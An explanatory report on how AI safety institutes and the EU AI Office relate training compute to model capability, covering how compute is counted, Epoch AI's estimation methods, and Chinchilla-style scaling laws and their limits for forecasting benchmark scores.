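# How AI safety institutes relate training compute to the growth of AI capability

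## The evaluators and the terms they use

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. As developers have used more of it, their models have generally become better at predicting text and passing tests, so the figure interests governments and others who have to judge what the next models will be able to do. Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, that test advanced models or advise ministers on their risks. These bodies differ in how they use training compute. Some compare capability (what a model can do when someone tries to get the best out of it) with release date rather than with compute. The European Union has written a compute figure into law.

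### The bodies

The United Kingdom founded its institute in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Beaumont (2025), writing as its director in *Our 2025 year in review*, said that the new name reflected a more focused remit and that staff had by then tested more than 30 advanced models. AISI tests models before and after release, and the government uses the findings in policy and in its dealings with AI companies, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Its advice does reach the prime minister. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's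 *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but much of the writing about it still uses its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The recent change probably stems from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". NIST's pages now use "SI" for what others call "AI". CAISSI's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help write guidelines and voluntary standards. The mandate singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and does not mention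 training compute.

CAISI has no regulatory powers either, and its position is weaker than AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June 2026, although NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Transformer also reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported a wider funding gap, with CAISI receiving about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's budget.

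Among the evaluators, only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. It is part of the European Commission and applies the AI Act's rules to general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as the ones behind chatbots). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models "with systemic risk" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

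The Commission also has an in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), for technical advice. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC worked closely with the AI Office and coordinated a pool of outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models and how to tell which might pose systemic risks. This work produced six external studies, one on training compute thresholds and the others on capabilities, safety benchmarks, how widely a model spreads, and what makes a model general or new. The AI Office and the JRC both do a safety institute's work for the EU, though neither is called one.

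The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 and has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The network compares methods and has no power over developers. Its first guidance document, completed around a 2026 meeting in Seoul, advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, getting a model's best performance and keeping results comparable, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

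The International AI Safety Report is a publication with the authority of a literature review, though people often cite it alongside the institutes. According to the Australian government's page on the *International AI safety report 2026*, independent experts write it to gather the scientific evidence for policymakers, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

### Operations, training and loss

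The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as 3.1 × 2.4. Training a large model takes so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and is ten times as large as 10^24. Charts of training compute usually give every tenfold increase the same width.

A cluster of chips makes the number more concrete. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each of which sustains 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 5 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^25 after two million seconds, or about 23 days. (Engineers write the speed of a chip as FLOP per second. Training compute is the total, however quickly the chips get there.)

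Most of the large models that institutes test begin with pre-training, in which the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next token in a huge body of text. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives a high probability to "Paris". After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

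Loss measures how inaccurate these predictions are. If the model gave probability *p* to the correct token, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.00. Researchers average the loss over millions of tokens, and lower is better. The average never reaches zero on ordinary text, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. It also isn't obvious how much, if at all, a fall in loss from 1.9 to 1.8 improves the skills that worry governments, such as chemistry or breaking into computers.

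Post-training is the next stage, in which developers may fine-tune the model on worked examples, such as several thousand questions with good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as writing a program, a checking program runs the code, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to code that worked. The operations used in post-training count toward training compute, and post-training can change what a model does in practice far more than one would expect from its share of the total.

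### Scores, horizons and budgets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. If a biology benchmark has 200 questions and a model gets 150 right, the model scores 75%. These scores make models easy to compare until the best ones approach 100%, when the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

The time horizon was a response to that problem, and it expresses capability as a length of task. Evaluators first find out how long each task takes a skilled person. If a model completes 80% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 10% of those that take eight hours, its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes and its 50% time horizon is one hour. These are the times a person needs, and the model may take three minutes or a whole day to do the same one-hour task. A 50% time horizon of one hour also means that the model fails half the tasks of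 that length.

Test-time compute (or inference compute) is the computation a model uses on a task after its training is over. Evaluators usually count it in tokens and limit it with a token budget. Tokens are a rough unit, since a larger model generally performs more operations per token than a smaller one of similar design. When AISI had models attack a simulated company network, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

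### Three relations that are easy to confuse

"Capability grows with compute" can mean that models trained with more compute score higher, or that a given model scores higher when it uses more compute on the task. People also say it about charts that show scores rising with release date but don't show compute. This section uses an invented model, Alder, to distinguish these meanings.

The developer of the model Alder used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train it and released it in March 2026. An institute tests Alder on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Alder solves 40 tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens per task, 55 with 10 million, and 65 with 100 million. The institute uses the result at 10 million tokens as its standard result.

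| Horizontal axis | How Alder appears | What can differ between the points |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | One dot at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, height 55 | Release date, training data, methods, tools |
| Release date | One dot at March 2026, height 55 | All of those except the date, and training compute as well |
| Test-time compute | A curve through 40, 55 and 65 | Only the token budget, as the model stays the same |

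Suppose the developer then gives Alder another 10^24 FLOP of post-training and releases the new version in September 2026. It solves 70 tasks at 10 million tokens. On the plot against release date, Alder's dot moves six months to the right and 15 tasks up. On the plot against training compute, it also moves up 15 tasks but barely moves to the right, because total training compute rose by only 2%. On the plot against test-time compute, the institute has to draw a new, higher curve. Someone who saw only the release dates and assumed that such a gain needs a much larger training run would be wrong.

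Suppose the best score on the benchmark rose by 40 tasks over two years, while training compute grew tenfold and evaluators raised the token budget from 1 million to 100 million. Alder gained 25 tasks from that budget increase alone. If other models respond as Alder does, training compute accounts for at most 15 of the 40 tasks, and better data and methods may account for some of those. A forecast that credited training compute with all 40 would overstate its effect more than twofold.

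The same confusion can arise with real results. AISI found that two recent open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. This gap in release dates doesn't show whether the open models caught up through more training compute or through better use of the compute their developers had. In the simulated network attack, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, but their costs differed. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra's median solve cost $429.

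The three relations are easy to confuse, partly because training compute describes only the model, while a score also depends on the model's tools, instructions and token budget. The network's members have begun to treat this as a measurement problem. They advise evaluators to consider inference settings when comparing results, and the Singapore institute has written separately on how to test whole systems rather than models alone, as AISI notes.

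### Why training compute attracts governments

Still, training compute has a practical advantage over every test score because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. The developer must plan the chips, electricity and weeks of reserved time that a large training run needs. The arithmetic for the 10,000-chip cluster also works for a run that starts next year. A benchmark result requires a finished model and access to it, and AISI and CAISI get that access only when a company agrees.

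Training compute also tracks cost. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the 23-day run costs about $11 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP on the same hardware would cost about $110 million. A rule that applies only above a high compute threshold therefore covers a few well-funded developers and exempts university groups and small firms, which makes it a useful first filter for an office with limited staff. According to AISI's summary, the French institute INESIA similarly advises evaluators short of time to begin with lightweight tests and go deeper only where a signal appears. A compute figure allows that kind of sorting before any testing. As chips get cheaper, however, more developers can afford any fixed number of operations, so a fixed threshold filters out fewer of them.

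Outsiders can also partly check the figure. Chip purchases and a data centre's power supply limit how many operations a company could have performed in a given period. If a developer publishes the size of its model and the amount of training data, an analyst can estimate the total from them. But outsiders cannot tell from a cluster's size how its owner divided it between training, experiments and serving customers. Even a developer with complete records has to decide which computations count as training a particular model, and different choices give different totals.

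## How training compute is counted

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips it used and how long they ran. Either calculation is a single multiplication. Deciding which computation to count is harder, and can change the total several hundredfold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for deciding what to count and for calculating the total. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) coordinated the study, but external researchers wrote it, so the rules are their proposals and not Commission policy.

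### From parameters and tokens

The parameter-based method uses this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To predict the token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about four more operations per parameter.

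Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives a training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out the operations that relate the tokens in a passage to one another, which grow with the length of the passage. These operations add little for Llama, because most of its training passages were about 8,000 tokens long and only about 5% of its training used passages of 131,000. Erben and colleagues included them and got a total of 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula's result was about 6% too low. They recommend a more detailed formula for models that train mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

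Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model can cause a larger error, because the model uses only some of them for each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for any one token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who put all the parameters into the formula would get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 20 times too high.

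Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe an unnamed model with 600 million parameters that trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A larger model, with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens and used less compute, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

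### From chips and time

The hardware-based method needs no information about the model's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory and for earlier calculations to finish.

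One of the European Commission's examples is a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of use on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and estimated the training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With 30% utilisation, the estimate would be 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. If each ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, together they performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second and needed 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 30% they would have needed 89 days, and at 50%, 54 days. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the two methods are at least compatible. A real check would use Meta's own figures for running time and utilisation.

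The peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an analyst who assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two. Both the study and the Commission ignore precision when counting operations, so an 8-bit operation and a 32-bit operation each count as one.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and lets a company keep its model's design secret. But it measures everything that ran on the chips, so if a rule exempts one technique, the chip records alone may not show how much to subtract. The method also misses computation on other companies' hardware, such as when a developer pays to use a rival's model to grade answers. The parameter-based method can assign operations to each stage of training, but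 the developer has to reveal more about the model.

### How closely the two methods agree

The study compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both. The data came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a public database of more than 3,200 AI systems. On average the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. This is encouraging, although developers that publish this much may keep better records than others.

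Erben and colleagues therefore propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one method gives 1.0 × 10^25 and the other 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.18 × 10^25, which is within about 20% of each estimate. It may be further from the true figure, since both estimates could be too low if the developer left the same stage of training out of each.

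The study is also inconsistent about which average to use. Its main text recommends the geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the two estimates differ. If the estimates are 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25, and the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10^25, which is below it.

The European Commission lets providers use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and requires them to document their assumptions. It did not adopt the double calculation. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25.

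### Which computation belongs to the model

Erben and colleagues count any computation that directly contributed to the finished model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it directly updated those parameters or created training material that depended on the model's state at the time.

AlphaGo Zero shows why it matters whether a count of training compute includes the computation used to produce training material. DeepMind trained this Go program entirely on games it played against itself. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations and used its neural network to judge them, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Training the network on that move took about 10^11 operations. The search therefore used about 540 times as much computation as the training, so a count of the training alone would include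 less than 0.2% of the total.

Erben and colleagues count the compute used for search as training compute, because the games it produced matched the network's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model. The same reasoning applies to the attempts that language models make during reinforcement learning. As developers do more reinforcement learning, counting these attempts will make a bigger difference to the total.

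Under the study's rules, a developer may also leave techniques out of its detailed accounts if together they used less than 20% of the training compute. Erben and colleagues chose 20% by rounding up the gap between the geometric mean and the separate estimates, reasoning that anything smaller would be within the measurement error. By their rough estimate, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on worked examples took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training, so it could easily be left out. Post-training is close to the limit for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, because it used about 20% of the model's compute.

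The exemption could still matter near a threshold. If a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and left out items worth 18%, its total would fall to 9.8 × 10^24. Small items can also greatly affect what a model can do, and under the study's proposal, the authority could ask for a specific technique to be counted whatever its size.

### How the Commission's rules differ

The European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, after taking advice from the JRC's pool of experts. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, a wider scope than the study's, which focuses on parameter updates.

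| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating reusable synthetic data that stays private | Excluded | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Excluded | Excluded |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded if only people learned from them |
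| Small items | May be left out if under 20% in total | No exemption by size |

The clearest disagreement is about synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

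The parameter-based method can be used to estimate how much compute generating samples adds. Suppose a developer generates 100 samples of equal length with a model the same size as the new one, then trains the new model once on 10 of them. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Generating the 100 samples therefore takes 200 units of compute, and training on the 10 chosen ones takes 60. The Commission counts both, for a total of 260, while the study counts only the 60 for training.

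Erben and colleagues exclude synthetic data generation because a developer can store the data and reuse it for other models. They also want to treat a company that makes its own data the same as one that buys it. The origin of a dataset can also be very hard to trace: the creators of UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers, used 17 models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their compute. These are good practical reasons, but the Commission's version is closer to the law. The Act's own explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

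The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public material. As worded, the exemption seems to let a developer lower its compute total by publishing the synthetic data it made. Few developers may want to do this, because they would lose a commercial advantage.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", which is often larger. Neither set of rules counts the computation used to train the teacher. If a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and 5 × 10^24 to train a student, the student's total excludes the teacher's 10^26. The study does count the teacher's computation during the student's training when the teacher produces detailed probabilities for the student to copy. The Commission's exemption mentions only the teacher's training, so its general rule probably covers this computation too.

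Model merging combines the parameters of several models into one. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, makes three specialised versions with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP each, and merges them. Erben and colleagues count the base once and add the three specialisations, which gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the total training compute of each version would count the base three times and give 2.55 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission requires the developer to include the compute that trained the combined parameters, but the guidelines contain no worked example with a shared base.

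The two approaches seem to differ more when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from finished models. If it combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the study would by default count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because joining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. The study acknowledges that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's wording suggests counting the sum, 10^26 FLOP.

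### When developers publish no figures

The AI Office is the only evaluator that can make a developer disclose its training compute. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record the figure in their technical documentation and provide it on request, though some open-source models are exempt. Erben and colleagues suggest that officials could check a declared figure against the energy used in training or the records of the company that rented out the chips. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two counting methods as evidence that a provider had broken the rules. That test would catch gross errors but would miss a developer that reported half its true total.

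Other people have to estimate the figure from public information. In *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, Epoch AI prefers the parameter-based calculation when the details are available, because the hardware-based one usually requires a guess about utilisation. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on V100s. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

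If a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It takes models with known training compute, fits an S-shaped curve between compute and score on each benchmark, and finds the compute at which the curve matches the new model's scores. It may use only models with similar algorithmic efficiency, since a model with better methods would otherwise appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects scores. The estimates are derived from an assumed relationship between the two, so including them would make that relationship look stronger than it is.

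The errors are much larger than the 1.4-fold gap between the two methods. Epoch AI labels each entry in its database with a range that it expects to contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Label | Error in either direction | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 |

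The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate is sometimes more certain than the label indicates. GPT-4's entry is speculative because Epoch AI had to infer its training time and hardware from second-hand reports. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At that rate, even the range for a confident estimate spans about a year and a half of growth.

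Developers sometimes release a partial figure. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, reported hearing from Anthropic that it had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that the model did not belong in the 10^26 FLOP class (quoted in Willison, 2025). Erben and colleagues cite a rough price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. At that price, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the estimate depends on what Anthropic included in the cost.

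Few public estimates exist for the training compute of individual 2026 models. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027, but the projection covers only notable models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. The ten latest items in its *Data Insights*, published between September and November 2026, include several on chip supply and computing capacity but none on the training compute of an individual model.

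Chip counts may be easier to obtain than details of training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the computing capacity available to five leading developers for research, training and customer use. These totals give an upper limit on the size of any one training run, but not its actual size.

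## From training compute to test scores

A government can't tell directly from a model's training compute what the model will be able to do, so researchers usually estimate this in two steps. They predict the model's loss from its training compute, then its benchmark scores from its loss. Loss is fairly predictable for models built in the same way, but scores are much harder to predict, especially on a single test.

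### From compute to loss

Most later work starts from a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They recorded the loss of each model and fitted a curve to the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

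N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. The term with N is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on limited text. People call a fitted curve of this kind a scaling law.

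The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the 2022 paper had rounded one exponent too coarsely and that its fitting program had stopped too early, which one of its lead authors confirmed. The corrected formula is:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

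Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. One split gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues derived an expression for it, and with the corrected constants the best number of parameters is about 0.12 × (compute / 6)^0.513. Putting three budgets into these formulas gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
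|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | 0.143 |
| 10^25 | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.095 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 0.063 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, so the first lowers the loss by 0.048 and the second by 0.032. The gains also look small as probabilities. Increasing compute a hundredfold lowers the loss from 1.960 to 1.880, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 14.1% to 15.3%.

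The table assumes that developers keep using the methods of 2022, but better methods and data have since lowered the loss that a given budget can reach. The table also assumes enough fresh text, because all the original models trained on less than one full pass through their data. The formula therefore doesn't show what happens when a developer runs out of text and repeats it.

The table also assumes a good balance between parameters and data. In 2022 most large models trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. To use 10^25 FLOP on that much text, a developer would need a model with 5.6 trillion parameters. The formula gives that model a loss of 1.967, slightly worse than a balanced run with a tenth of the compute.

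DeepMind tested the effect of the balance between model size and training data by comparing two models that used about the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Models with about the same training compute can therefore score several points apart, even when the difference in their losses is small.

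### How far the curve reaches

A model at the top of both of DeepMind's ranges, with 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, would have used 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The prediction for 10^26 FLOP therefore assumes at least 2,000 times the compute of any model used to fit the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had only Gopher and Chinchilla to check the formula at larger scale, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets than the formula implies.

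The 2022 Chinchilla paper's advice on how to balance model size and training data has held up better than its exact constants. Those constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit and got about 20, which agrees with the paper's two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice under several variations of the original analysis.

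The predicted loss is less certain. At 10^25 FLOP, the original constants give 1.838, while the corrected ones give 1.912. This gap of 0.074 is almost as large as the fall in loss between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP in the table, even though both fits describe largely the same experiments. The standard error on the corrected floor is 0.03, about the same as the fall in loss from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

More careful fitting doesn't remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the usual way to each of four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed DeepMind data. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. Reaching a given loss took 14 to 146 times as much compute on the most pessimistic curve as on the most optimistic one, depending on the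 dataset.

This happens because the constants can compensate for one another. A curve with a high floor and a steep fall can look the same over the observed range as one with a low floor and a gentle fall. They separate only at scales where nobody has trained a model. Some of the disagreement came from poor fitting, since the usual procedure missed the best achievable fit by between 2% and 180%. But on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best fit that still differed by a factor of 75.

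*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training set-up, evaluation and curve fitting can also change the conclusions significantly. Many of the papers left out details needed to repeat the work. A forecast for the next tenfold increase in compute is more reliable than one for a 300-fold increase, but an evaluator should ask for a range in either case.

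Erben and colleagues show a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly reached lower loss. This general direction is well established, but exactly how far loss will fall is uncertain.

### From loss to benchmark scores

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and on a multiple-choice test with four options it rarely falls far below 25%. A plot of scores against compute therefore tends to form a stretched S. The curve is flat while models are mostly guessing, rises steeply once they start to solve the tasks, and flattens again when few tasks remain.

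Researchers often describe this with the logistic function, score = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x measures the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the test. Suppose x rises by 2 with every tenfold increase in training compute, on a test where guessing earns nothing:

| Training compute (FLOP) | x | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | −4 | 2% |
| 10^23 | −2 | 12% |
| 10^24 | 0 | 50% |
| 10^25 | 2 | 88% |
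| 10^26 | 4 | 98% |

Ability grows at a constant rate in this example, but the score rises by 10 points, then 38, then 38, then 10. An analyst who has seen only the smallest model would have to guess how much x rises with each tenfold increase in compute. A guess of 1.5 would give a forecast of 27% at 10^24, where the true score is 50%.

Forecasters often add an intermediate measure, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes. They predict how much probability the model will give to the correct answers on the test, then convert that into a score. This probability is more directly related to the test than average loss is, because most of the tokens in that average have nothing to do with the test's subject. For example, a model could improve at chemistry while its average loss barely changed, or lower its loss by predicting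 web pages better without learning any chemistry.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in how well they performed tasks. It also notes that researchers had not tried earlier forecasting methods on hard reasoning tests, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. These tests are closer to the abilities that concern governments than the simple tests researchers used to develop most of the methods.

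*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens rather than from the average loss, without assuming an S-shaped curve. Across 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of the usual logistic curves. This suggests that averaging the losses discards useful information. However, the method extrapolates from a series of earlier measurements, so it seems better suited to forecasting the rest of a training run than to forecasting a model that a developer has only planned.

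### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some abilities have seemed to appear all at once. Small models get almost nothing right on a task, somewhat larger ones do no better, and then a much larger one does well. Researchers call these abilities emergent. They would be a serious problem for anyone predicting what large models will do from small ones, because the small models' scores would not show that the ability was coming.

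One explanation is that the scoring method creates the jump. Suppose a task requires a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with the same probability. If that probability rises from 60% to 80% and then to 95%, the chance of getting all five digits right rises from 8% to 33% and then to 77%. A benchmark that gives no credit for partly correct answers makes steady progress look like a sharp rise. If researchers scored each digit instead, they would see the model improving before its benchmark score rose sharply.

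Another explanation is that the charts had too few models. A developer may have only five models spread over a huge range of compute, and a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump if no model falls on the steep part. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tested this by combining models from many developers. It used four tasks that an earlier paper had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With more models on the chart, the results followed smooth S-shaped curves. The researchers could often predict where performance would start to rise sharply using only models that did slightly better than chance.

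These predictions used the models' scores on other benchmarks. When Ruan and colleagues used training compute instead, the predictions were much worse. Performance on a task can therefore be predictable from other benchmark scores but not from compute, which is what a government is likely to know before training begins.

Some tasks do not follow a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalysed models from only two earlier projects and found that, in most cases, task scores had no predictable relation to how well the models predicted text. As models improved at predicting text, some scores rose suddenly, some showed no trend, and some fell. All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate an improvement but can't turn it into a decline, so it doesn't fully explain these results. The paper does not rule out that better measurement would make more tasks predictable.

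The dispute over scoring also matters less to a safety institute than to a scientist. If a model can do harm only by completing every step of a task, the institute should forecast the chance that it completes them all, even if that chance rises sharply. Scoring the steps separately is still useful because it can show progress before the final score rises.

### Why averages are easier to predict

Erben and colleagues conclude that compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks, but well enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks. They do not consider it a reliable predictor of performance on individual tasks.

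Average scores are more predictable partly because errors cancel. Suppose a forecaster is typically wrong by 10 points on each subject of a 57-subject benchmark, and the errors are independent. The typical error in the average would be 10 divided by the square root of 57, or about 1.3 points. Averaging also smooths out sharp rises in individual subjects when they happen at different amounts of compute. But it doesn't reduce errors that affect every subject, such as failing to foresee an improvement in training data.

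A model with a higher average score can still do worse on some subjects. Chinchilla's average MMLU score was 7.6 points higher than Gopher's, and it did better on 51 subjects, the same on two, and worse on four, including college mathematics and econometrics.

Post-training makes performance on single tasks even harder to predict, because developers can use it to improve a particular skill. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the original training.

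### Recent tests of the link between compute and scores

Some recent evidence on predicting scores from compute is more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* skips the intermediate measure and fits accuracy directly to training compute. It reports that several popular benchmarks follow predictable curves, even when developers change the ratio of data to parameters. This result and the finding that predictable relations are often absent could both be true, because a relation may hold for popular tests and one way of training but fail when either changes.

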